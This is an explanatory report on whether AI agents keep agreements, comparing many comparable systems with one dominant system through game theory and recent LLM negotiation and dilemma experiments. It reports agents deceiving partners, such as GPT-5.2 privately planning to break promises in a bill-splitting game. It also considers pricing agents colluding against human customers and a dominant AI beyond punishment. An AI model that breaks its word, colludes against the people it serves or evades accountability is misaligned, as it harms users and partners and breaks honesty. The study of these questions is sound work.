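# Cooperation and defection among AI agents: many systems compared with one dominant system

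## The two scenarios and the basic dilemma of keeping an agreement

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that chooses its own actions over many steps to carry out a task. Agents can buy, sell, write code and negotiate, and some of their dealings with other agents rest on agreements. An agreement here is an understanding in which each party gives up an immediate gain in return for the others doing the same. For example, a seller ships goods before the payment clears, or two developers both hold back a system that either could profitably release. A party cooperates when it keeps an agreement and defects when it breaks one for its own gain.

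Whether AI systems will keep their agreements depends partly on the character their developers give them and partly on their situation: who else is around, how strong the others are, and what they can do to a party that cheats. Economists and game theorists have studied for decades how such situations affect people, firms and states. How well AI systems keep agreements may depend greatly on whether the world contains many powerful systems or a single one that nobody can punish.

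### Many systems or one

In a multipolar scenario, there are several powerful AI systems and none of them can override all the others. In the other scenario, there is a dominant system, an AI system so strong that no other party or group of parties can punish it by force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the extreme case, a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A singleton doesn't have to be an AI, and a world government would also qualify. A dominant system need not be a singleton, because other parties may still run their own affairs, own things it has a use for, and refuse to trade with it.

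Neither definition depends on how many systems exist. A world with a thousand AI systems still has a dominant system if one of them could defeat the other 999 together, and two evenly matched systems are enough for a multipolar scenario.

Most real cases will lie between the two scenarios. Suppose a leader has strength 5, three rivals have strength 2 each, and strengths add up. The leader beats any one or two rivals but loses to all three together, so whether it counts as dominant depends on whether the three would keep an agreement to act together. The number of parties can also be unclear, because a company can run a million copies of one model. The copies may amount to one party if they share a goal and coordinate, but they are closer to a million parties if each serves a different customer and the customers' interests clash.

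It also matters who is dealing with whom, and discussions of whether AI "will keep its word" often don't distinguish between the cases. When AI systems deal with each other as equals, each has something to lose if the other retaliates. When a strong system deals with a weak one, the weak one has little to retaliate with, so any restraint on the strong one has to come from third parties, its own need for trade, or its values. When AI systems deal with humans, the humans currently own the systems, train them and can switch them off, but in some scenarios humans become the weak party. Evidence about one of these cases doesn't carry over to another. For example, two pricing agents that reliably keep an agreement with each other may have agreed to overcharge their human customers.

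### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents, A and B, each control a block of computing time, A's at night and B's during the day. Each block is worth 1 to its original holder and 2 to the other agent, so they agree to swap. They must release their blocks at the same time, without seeing whether the other has done so, and they will never deal with each other again.

If both release, each gets something worth 2. If both hold on, each keeps its own block, worth 1. If A holds on while B releases, A has both blocks, worth 3 to it, and B has nothing. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

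| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, meaning that the game is played only once. Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation, here 3), R for joint cooperation (the reward, 2), P for joint defection (the punishment, 1) and S for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff, 0). Other numbers would also work, as long as T > R > P > S.

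If B releases its block, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B keeps its block, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets A exactly 1 more whatever B does, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. This use of "dominates" is unrelated to dominant systems, since even a weak player can have a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

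A does better by defecting however much it trusts B, so a lack of trust is at most part of the problem. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. Cooperating then gives A an average of 2q, and defecting gives 3q + (1 − q), which is 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, including q = 1, when A is certain that B will cooperate. Exchanging promises beforehand does not help, because a promise alone does not change the payoffs in the table.

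A well-trained AI system might simply be honest. The theory allows for this, since payoffs are supposed to include everything a party cares about. An agent that puts a value of more than 1 on keeping its word would cooperate here, and for that agent the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But whether particular systems turn out this way is an empirical question, and recent language models mostly defect when researchers put them in one-shot dilemmas.

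In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Joint defection is an equilibrium. If A alone switches to cooperation, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not, because A alone could switch to defection and raise its payoff from 2 to 3. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players, and this one leaves both worse off than joint cooperation would.

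Most dealings aren't one-shot. Parties that expect to meet again are in a repeated game, and the discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose an agent's user values a payoff next month at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and there is an 80 percent chance that the two agents deal again. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and a payoff of 2 next month counts as 1.52 now. For AI agents, the chance of another round could be the less reliable factor, because a developer may retire the model or the user may switch to a competitor's. If δ is high enough, the prospect of losing later payoffs can outweigh the extra 1 from cheating today.

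### Why courts may not settle the matter

People who trade with strangers usually have another remedy, the law. A court changes the payoffs in the table. If it catches a defector with probability p and takes an amount L from it, defecting still gains an extra 1 but loses pL on average, so cooperating is better once pL is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, the court has to catch more than one defector in four, so catching one in ten is not enough.

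To deter cheating, a court has to find the party that cheated, establish what it did and take something from it. AI agents complicate each step. An operator can copy an agent, give the copy a new name and delete the original after a profitable betrayal, so a penalty attached to the original's identity would not deter the operator.

Establishing what happened may be harder still. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a new economic layer in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the related point that people designed today's institutions for people and assumed that oversight at human speed is enough. Speed alone may be manageable, since software can keep logs for a judge to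 read later. Hidden actions are a worse problem, since an agent that promised to keep a customer's highest price confidential might use the figure in its next negotiation and leave no record.

It is also unclear whose court would settle disputes. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the likely outcome is a handful of platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. In legal terms, this is roughly the multipolar scenario. The problem is simpler but worse with a dominant system, because a judgment binds an unwilling party only if somebody can enforce it, and by definition nobody can enforce one against a system that is beyond punishment. The system might obey the court anyway, but something other than the court would explain why.

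The arguments against relying on courts are weaker when an identifiable person or company is behind the agent. If a firm's purchasing agent cheats a supplier, a court can still locate the firm and take money from its bank account. The arguments are strongest for agents whose owners can't be traced, agents that act on their own behalf, and systems more powerful than the state that would judge them.

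### Agents that already trade

Some of this trade has already begun on a small scale. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a classified-ads market in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each person posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human involvement. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

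Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The participants didn't notice the difference, and rated deals by either model as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the neutral middle. This matters for punishment because people can't retaliate for a loss they haven't noticed, although a worse price is not the same as a broken agreement.

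*Project Deal* couldn't show whether the agents would have kept their word. The employees brought in the goods themselves, and Anthropic settled the money by adjusting the gift card each of them received at the end, so no agent could withhold payment. The traders were also colleagues, so anyone who failed to hand over an item would have had to face the buyer at work. One employee told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the people on the other side were coworkers.

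The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto a trading floor. The agents' rankings of ten books matched their users' own on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When Anthropic re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

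On 5 December 2026 Yale University's weekly roundup featured an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The figures match the tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale. In each negotiation, a buyer with a secret maximum price and a seller with a secret minimum had up to ten rounds to reach a deal. Five models from 2025 met in all 25 pairings of buyer and seller, over the same 600 listings. A deal could benefit both sides in 400 of the listings, but no price could do so in the other 200.

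OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, capturing 47.2 percent of the available gain as a buyer and 77.0 percent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own minimum, then conceded fast enough to close 95.6 percent of the possible deals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the quickest to concede as a buyer, kept only 24.3 percent of the gain and also closed the fewest deals. So an accommodating agent isn't necessarily successful. It isn't necessarily cooperative in the game theorist's sense either, since an agent can bargain very hard and still keep the agreement in full.

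In the failures that Bergemann and colleagues recorded, agents let down their own side. In the listings where no deal made sense, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, playing the seller against o3, accepted a price below its own minimum 11.5 percent of the time. Agents could not break an agreement with the other side, because offers were binding and the negotiation ended as soon as one party accepted. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested newer models under similar conditions in supply-chain bargaining. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max faced one another in 1,440 negotiations and closed a deal in every one. These results don't show what the models would do after a deal if one of them could profit by backing out.

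This limit applies even to a contest inspired by work on the prisoner's dilemma. MIT Sloan reports that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues drew on the tournaments of around 1980 in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod pitted strategies for the dilemma against one another. They invited people from more than 40 countries to build negotiating agents, which then competed against each other. But the scenarios were negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with many clauses, and the agents' task was to get good terms.

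To test promise-keeping, an experimenter would have to add a step after the agreement, in which the seller decides whether to ship and the buyer decides whether to pay. That step poses the same dilemma as the swap of computing time, and a party again gains 1 by cheating. The question for any pair of AI systems is then what a party loses by breaking its word and who can impose that loss. Among many systems of comparable strength, those who might impose it include the cheated party, the cheater's other trading partners and rivals waiting to take over its business. None of them can use force against a dominant system, so they can only withhold whatever it still needs from them.

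## When two parties keep an agreement

The simplest way to punish a cheater is to stop cooperating with it. This requires no court or allies, but it works only if both parties expect to deal with each other again and the cheater cares about those later dealings.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example now swap computing time every day, with no end date. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other defects once and then defecting forever.

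If A keeps the agreement, it gets R every day. Tomorrow's payoff counts δ times as much as today's, the next day's δ² times as much, and so on, so the total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If A cheats today, it gets T once. B never cooperates again, and A's best reply to a permanent defector is to defect too, so A gets P on every later day:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

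δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 1/2. By cheating, A gains 1 today and loses 1 on every later day, and at δ = 1/2 those later losses add up to exactly 1. With the earlier example's δ of 0.76, A gets 2 / 0.24 = 8.33 from keeping the agreement and 3 + 0.76 / 0.24 = 6.17 from cheating, so A does not cheat. B's threat is also credible, because once A is going to defect every day, B loses nothing by doing the same.

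The size of the temptation matters as much as patience. At δ = 0.76, A would later lose 3.17 from a breakdown, so it would break the agreement for any one-off gain larger than that, however long the two had cooperated. A good record in small trades is therefore weak evidence of how a party will behave in a very large one.

### When cheating goes unnoticed

In this calculation, B sees the defection as soon as the day is over. Some cheating is harder to spot. A might slow down the machines it lends to B by a few percent, or quietly use data it had promised to keep confidential. Suppose B notices only after k rounds of cheating and cooperates until then. A gets T for k rounds and P ever after, which is worth

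T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Comparing this with R / (1 − δ) and multiplying by (1 − δ) again gives R ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), or

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With k = 1, this is the original condition. The required δ climbs quickly from there.

| Rounds before B notices (k) | Lowest δ at which A keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.99 |

Agents with a δ of 0.76 can keep the agreement if B takes two rounds to notice, since 0.76² is 0.58, but not if B takes three, since 0.76³ is 0.44.

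The formula implies that dealing faster makes cooperation easier only to the extent that cheating is also detected faster. This limits the common argument that fast AI systems should find cooperation easy. If two programs deal a thousand times a day, the next deal is seconds away and δ is very close to 1, which helps if each side can check every delivery. But if cheating only comes to light in a monthly audit, k is about 30,000 and δᵏ is the weight A gives today to payoffs a month from now. That weight must still be at least 1/2, and dealing faster doesn't change it. Automated checks may well speed up detection for things like delivery times, but probably not for the misuse of confidential information.

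### When both sides know the last round

Suppose A and B both know that they will swap for ten days and then never again. On day ten they have no future swaps to lose, so they are in a one-shot game and both defect. On day nine, each knows that the other will defect tomorrow whatever happens today, so neither has a reason to cooperate today either. The same reasoning applies to day eight, and so on back to day one. Game theorists call this backward induction. An agreement of a thousand rounds fails in the same way if both know when it ends.

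If the end is uncertain, the argument doesn't apply, because it has to start from a round that both sides know to be the last. The calculation with δ therefore works even though nobody deals forever, as long as there's a sufficient chance of another round after each one. An AI agent's announced retirement date could act as a known last round, at least if its successor won't take over its relationships.

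Real players rarely follow backward induction all the way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included ten about cooperation, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts stated the number of rounds, usually ten. People in comparable experiments cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round ten, down from nearly 100 percent in round one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9 percent, stayed above 54 percent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten. OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano never reached 3 percent in any round.

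Gemini keeps the agreement while it has something to lose, then cheats once at the end, as a shrewd player would against an opponent that cooperates as long as the player does. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may just not apply backward induction. These larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing. Some of those strategies always defect, so part of Claude's decline in cooperation from round one to round ten may be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end.

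### Mistakes and forgiveness

Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance per round of mistaking the other's cooperation for defection, perhaps because a network fault delayed a delivery. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two agents that deal once a minute would typically stop cooperating within the hour, although neither had cheated.

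Tit for tat is more forgiving. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it retaliates once for each defection and resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does. It was the simplest entry in Axelrod's two tournaments and won both. But a single mistake can trap two tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation. If A wrongly believes that B defected, A defects in return, B copies A in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each gets 3 and 0 alternately, an average of 1.5, which is better than the 1 they would get under grim trigger but worse than the 2 they got before the mistake.

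The usual fix is to forgive some defections. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) included a "generous" tit for tat that ignores 10 percent of defections, which would end a feud of this kind after about ten rounds on average. The drawback is that forgiveness makes cheating more rewarding. If B ignores a share g of defections, A gains 1 by cheating once, and with probability 1 − g it loses 2 in the next round, when A cooperates and B retaliates. Cheating doesn't pay as long as δ(1 − g) is at least 1/2. Forgiving 10 percent of defections therefore raises the required δ only from 0.50 to 0.56, which is worth accepting if mistakes are common. At δ = 0.76, B could forgive about a third of defections.

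Of the language models Affonso tested, most of those that cooperate at all are closer to strict tit for tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6 and 0.3 percent, which is close to grim trigger. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent), so an opponent could profit by cheating it. If two agents forgave as rarely as Opus 4.6 did, a feud that started by accident would last more than 20 rounds on average. In deployment, where messages get lost and tools fail, how readily agents forgive could matter more than how cooperative they are at the start.

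### The folk theorem and its limits

Grim trigger and tit for tat are two of many strategies that can support cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if the game has no known end and δ is close enough to 1, any pattern of play that gives each player a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself can arise in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is P, or 1.

Joint cooperation, which gives each agent 2 per round, can be stable, but so can much less fair arrangements. Suppose A always cooperates, while B defects every third round. A then averages 1.33 per round and B averages 2.33. Since A would get only 1 per round if cooperation broke down, A can rationally accept this indefinitely. A stable agreement between two AI systems may therefore still be unfair to one of them.

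Joint defection in every round is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ. If A expects B to defect forever, A can't do better than defect. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but gives no reason to expect that they'll choose it. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that almost any behavior over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with equilibrium. An outsider who watches two systems cooperate for a year therefore can't infer from the theory which equilibrium they have chosen, or that they will cooperate the next year.

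Unlike in the one-shot game, A's trust in B now affects what A should do. Suppose A thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Compared with always defecting, starting with cooperation loses A 1 in the first round if B always defects, and gains it (2δ − 1) / (1 − δ) if B plays grim trigger. A should therefore cooperate if q is at least (1 − δ) / δ, so it needs less trust in B when the future matters more. At δ = 0.5, A must be certain that B plays grim trigger. At 0.76, q must be at least 32 percent, and at 0.9 only 11 percent.

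### What sets δ for an AI system

In some respects AI systems look well suited to long relationships. Software doesn't age, and an operator can restore it from a backup or run it for decades. It can keep complete records of past dealings, which helps it detect a broken agreement sooner. AI systems also have no obvious reason to share the human tendency to prefer a smaller reward now over a larger one later.

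But developers replace models often, and this lowers δ more when the parties deal less often. If two agents meet daily and a model lasts about six months, the chance of replacement before the next deal is about 1 in 180, which barely lowers δ. If they meet once a quarter and there is an even chance of replacement in between, a δ that would otherwise be 0.95 falls to 0.475, just below the threshold. This assumes that the agent doesn't care what happens after its replacement. An agent acting for a company has reason to care, since the company will still be there, just as a firm's reputation outlasts the employees who made its deals.

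Replacing a model also affects what the other party can expect. Affonso measured a cooperation rate of 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 6.3 percent for its successor in the small-model line, GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. After an update, what a partner had learned about an agent's behavior over hundreds of rounds could be out of date. A partner that expects the update has less reason to cooperate beforehand.

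Memory wipes weaken the punishment. Many agents start each session without any record of earlier ones unless the operator supplies it. If the victim remembers a defection with probability m, the cheater still gains 1 but loses the later payoffs only with that probability, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 / (1 + m). With perfect memory, the minimum δ is 1/2, as before. It rises to 0.67 if the victim remembers half the time, and to 0.91 if it remembers one time in ten. Wiping the cheater's memory doesn't have this effect, as long as the victim can still recognise the cheater.

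Disposable copies, which already make court penalties ineffective, also reduce δ to zero if the other side can't trace them to their operator. If the operator instead runs all its copies under one name that it can't easily abandon, a partner can hold all of them responsible for what one of them did. The copies then form a single party with many future dealings and a lot to lose.

So the technology could raise or lower δ, and much of the effect depends on operators, who choose whether an agent has a lasting name, whether it keeps its records, and whether its successor honours its agreements.

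### Whether language models respond to the future

A high δ helps sustain cooperation only if agents take it into account. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested whether language models do this by running tournaments in which the models played in pairs, against classic strategies and each other. In the prompt, they told each model the chance that the match would end after each round and told it to maximise its total score. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the grim-trigger threshold is again 1/2. Cooperation was therefore sustainable when the chance of ending was 10 or 25 percent, but not when it was 75 percent.

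At 75 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost all the time, which is the right choice under the theory, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating almost all the time. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase of a tournament, and in one tournament this eliminated the OpenAI agent. The models explained nearly 32,000 moves in writing, and they often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using. However, the models were small, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

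Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, separated the effect of an uncertain future from the effect of the wording. They repeated an experiment first run with people, this time using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Some prompts stated the chance of another round (0, 0.5 or 0.75), and others stated a fixed number of rounds (1, 2 or 4) equal to the average number those chances would produce. The table shows how often the players cooperated.

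| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 50% chance | 27% | 38% |
| 75% chance | 38% | 38% |
| Exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |

A game with zero chance of another round is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two alike. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 percent crosses the grim-trigger threshold, which is 54 percent with this experiment's payoffs. People cooperated more as a result, but the models on average did not. Individual models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in at least 98 percent of rounds whenever the prompt gave a probability, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never exceeded 9 percent.

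More recent evidence fits the theory better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, an experiment from 2026, agents took turns deciding whether to help one another, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more at higher values, and the effect was clearest for reasoning models. The agents could also gossip about one another, so one that refused to help risked losing more than a single partner. Together, the results suggest that models which reason at length respond to the discount factor somewhat as the theory implies, and that for other models the phrasing of the prompt can matter more than the incentives.

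### Whether agents do what they announce

In most of these experiments, the players never promise anything. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of whether agents honour their stated intentions. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and chose its action after seeing everyone's announcements. The announcements were not binding. After each round, the agents saw what the others had done and rated how much they trusted them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games in groups of five, ten rounds at a time, making about 126,000 individual decisions.

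How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. The rate ranged from 15 to 97 percent for GPT-5.2, from 0 to 62 percent for Claude and from 10 to 99 percent for Llama. Claude's 0 percent rate came in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, so if the others make a full effort, an agent earns most by keeping its promise to do the same.

In the game closest to the prisoner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. If all of them order the cheap dish, each gets 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. A single diner who orders the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one gets 6.80 and leaves them with 1.80 each. GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in this game. It typically promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, and its private plan nearly always included the deception.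 Llama broke 98 percent of its announcements, but it wasn't defecting, because it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Its groups earned almost the full 3 each.

Honesty also does not imply cooperation. Groups of Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6 percent in the second, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00 because they had begun to say truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the same model did become more cooperative. Its broken announcements fell from 100 to 8 percent over ten rounds, and its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 for full cooperation. GPT-5.2 became just as honest in that game but ended up contributing almost nothing.

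Some features of the design probably encouraged deception. The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome, and asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say. The first-round prompts gave no hint of a second round, so agents may have thought they were in a one-shot game. This would explain why some of them lied so much at first and less later. The models wrote their private plans on request, and these plans may not reflect what drove their choices.

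When Shi and colleagues mixed the models, repeating the game did little to protect the more trusting one. A lone Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents in the dining game earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, even after they had repeatedly broken their word. Grim trigger and tit for tat deter cheating only if the victim stops cooperating. A cheater may also move on to new partners. Shi and colleagues cite a benchmark, CoopEval, in which repetition produced cooperation that deteriorated when agents faced varying partners.

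## How other trading partners punish a broken agreement

An agent that deals with a single partner can lose only that partner by cheating. When there are many systems of similar strength, each usually has several partners, and if it cheats one, the others may stop dealing with it too. Economists call this kind of third-party punishment community enforcement. It can deter breaches that the victim alone could not, but only if the other partners hear about the breach and the cheater can't easily replace them.

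### Counting the partners a cheater would lose

Suppose agent A has several partners, each worth 1 per round to it. A gains 10 once by cheating a partner, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. If the victim leaves, A loses 1 in every later round, which has a present value of 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 4. With only one partner, A gains 10 and loses 4, so it does better by cheating.

Now suppose A has five partners, and all of them stop trading with it (a boycott) if it cheats any one of them. A still gains 10 by cheating but now loses 5 × 4 = 20, so it keeps its agreements. Three partners would be enough, since A would lose 3 × 4 = 12.

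A boycott can deter cheating even if some partners never hear of the breach. A loses 4 when the victim leaves, and would lose another 16 if the other four partners left too. If each of the four has a probability f of hearing and leaving, A's expected loss is 4 + 16f. Cheating gains A 10, so f must be at least 37.5 percent to make honesty the better choice. A boycott can also work if the news arrives late. If all four leave d rounds after the victim, A loses 4 + 16 × 0.8ᵈ in total. With a four-round delay the loss is 10.6, which is still enough, but a five-round delay reduces it to 9.2 and makes cheating worthwhile.

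This assumes that A cheats one partner and the others find out before A can cheat them. If A can defraud all five in the same round, it gains 50 and loses 20, so cheating is profitable again. Cheating every partner at once is probably easier for software than for a human trader, because an operator can update every copy of an agent within minutes and have them all break their agreements together.

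### When it helps to link relationships

The same arithmetic explains a result about price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked whether firms that meet in several markets find it easier to keep prices high, since a firm that cheats in one market risks retaliation in all of them. They found that linking identical markets adds nothing, because a firm that expects retaliation everywhere might as well cheat everywhere. With M identical markets, the gain from cheating and the later loss are both M times as large, so the comparison doesn't change. In the example, 50 against 20 is 10 against 4 with both numbers multiplied by five.

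Linking unequal relationships can help sustain cooperation. Suppose that cheating four of A's partners would bring only 2 each, while cheating the fifth would still bring 10. If A loses only the partner it cheats, a loss of 4, the four easy agreements hold and the fifth fails. If all five partners leave after any breach, A's best way to cheat is to cheat them all at once, which gains 4 × 2 + 10 = 18 but loses 20. A therefore keeps all five agreements. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example with two firms and two markets. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5 in one market and 0.707 in the other when they are separate, but only 0.618 when they are linked, because the easier market has incentive to spare.

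*Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations* (Li and Powell, 2018) showed that even identical relationships are worth linking if the temptation to cheat varies over time. Suppose A gains 10 by cheating a given partner in one round out of five, and 1 in the others. A lone partner can't rely on A in the tempting rounds, since A loses only 4 if it loses that partner. But if A has hundreds of linked partners whose tempting rounds come at different times, it gains only about 2.8 per partner, the average temptation, by cheating them all at once, and still loses 4 per partner. The agreement then only has to make exceptions for the rare rounds in which unusually many partners are tempting to cheat.

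The drawback of linking is that trouble in one relationship can spread to the others. Thomas considers two markets that each have a 1/4 chance of a slump that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, there is a 1/16 chance that cooperation collapses in both. If they respond to trouble in either market by ending cooperation in both, the chance is 7/16.

### Public records and their limits

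Other partners can punish a breach only if they learn of it, most simply from a public record. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that patient traders who keep changing partners can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates by a fixed rule. Whether the cheater meets its victim again then matters little, because its next partner can read the label. With the standard payoffs and permanent punishment, the required δ is again 1/2.

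The updating rule is hard to design. Suppose agent C refuses to deliver to agent B. If B recently cheated someone, C was punishing B and should keep its own good reputation, but if B is honest, C is the cheat. B's apparent cheating may itself have been a punishment, so an observer also needs the history of B's alleged victim, and then of the parties that victim dealt with. The amount of information needed can grow without limit, as *Community enforcement using modal actions* (Jindani, 2019) points out.

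Biologists and game theorists study this problem as indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. The crudest rule, image scoring, rates an agent by its past cooperation minus its defections. Traders lose points for punishing cheats, so they have a reason to leave punishment to others. Under the better-known "leading eight" rules, an agent's reputation also depends on the standing of those it helped or refused. However, *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work in which these rules became unstable when observers had private, noisy information and so disagreed about who was in good standing.

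In Kandori's model, a central clearinghouse avoids such disagreements. It detects each deviation and labels the deviator with the number of punishment rounds remaining. Anyone who fails to punish a labelled trader is labelled too. A trading platform could do this for AI agents, at least for deliveries and payments it can check, but the traders would then depend on the platform's honesty.

Jindani's alternative needs no clearinghouse, but each agent must deal with several partners at once. Observers then compare an agent's behavior with what most others did in the same round. An agent that defected against a partner the others cooperated with is probably a cheat, and one that cooperated with a partner the others were punishing has failed to help punish it. In Jindani's prisoner's dilemma example, observers need to look back only one round.

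### Punishment without records

Kandori also found that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when each trader knows only its own experience. Each trader cooperates until a partner defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. If A cheats, its victim defects against its next partner, who then does the same, and eventually A starts to meet partners who defect. Game theorists call this contagion. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a community of 1,000 the breach takes at least ten rounds to reach everybody, but a sufficiently patient agent would still rather not start the process.

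It's less obvious that the victim would then defect against its next partner. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains that the first victim may do better by cooperating with that partner, because this slows the collapse of cooperation and preserves some profitable trade. Kandori's proof therefore requires that a player lose a lot by cooperating with a defector, and in large communities this loss has to be implausibly high.

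In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison solved this problem by making the punishment milder. In his version, everyone sees the same random number after each round, and if it is high enough, an amnesty begins and all traders return to cooperation. With the right chance of an amnesty, the threat still deters a first breach, but a victim has too little to gain from holding back the spread of defection. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient traders don't need the random number.

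The amnesty also limits the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's original strategy, one accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. Under Ellison's, cooperation survives most of the time even if every trader has a small, independent chance of defecting by mistake in each round. But contagion still punishes many innocent traders for one trader's breach. A system that identifies cheats by name can avoid this.

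### A few agents that always defect

Ellison was more worried about a trader who defects in every round, whatever the others do. An AI agent might do this because it has a persistent bug or because its operator intends to cheat everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, analysed a community in which each member has a small probability of being such a trader and nobody knows which members are. They found that if the traders are anonymous, cooperation vanishes as the community grows, however patient the other traders are and whatever strategies they use.

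In an anonymous community, one trader's defection does a little harm to everyone, and nobody can trace it. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of being one that always defects, there will typically be between 90 and 110 such agents. A normal agent could imitate them, and it has a reason not to only if one more defector would noticeably reduce cooperation. When the number of defectors is this uncertain, one more makes almost no difference to how much the others cooperate.

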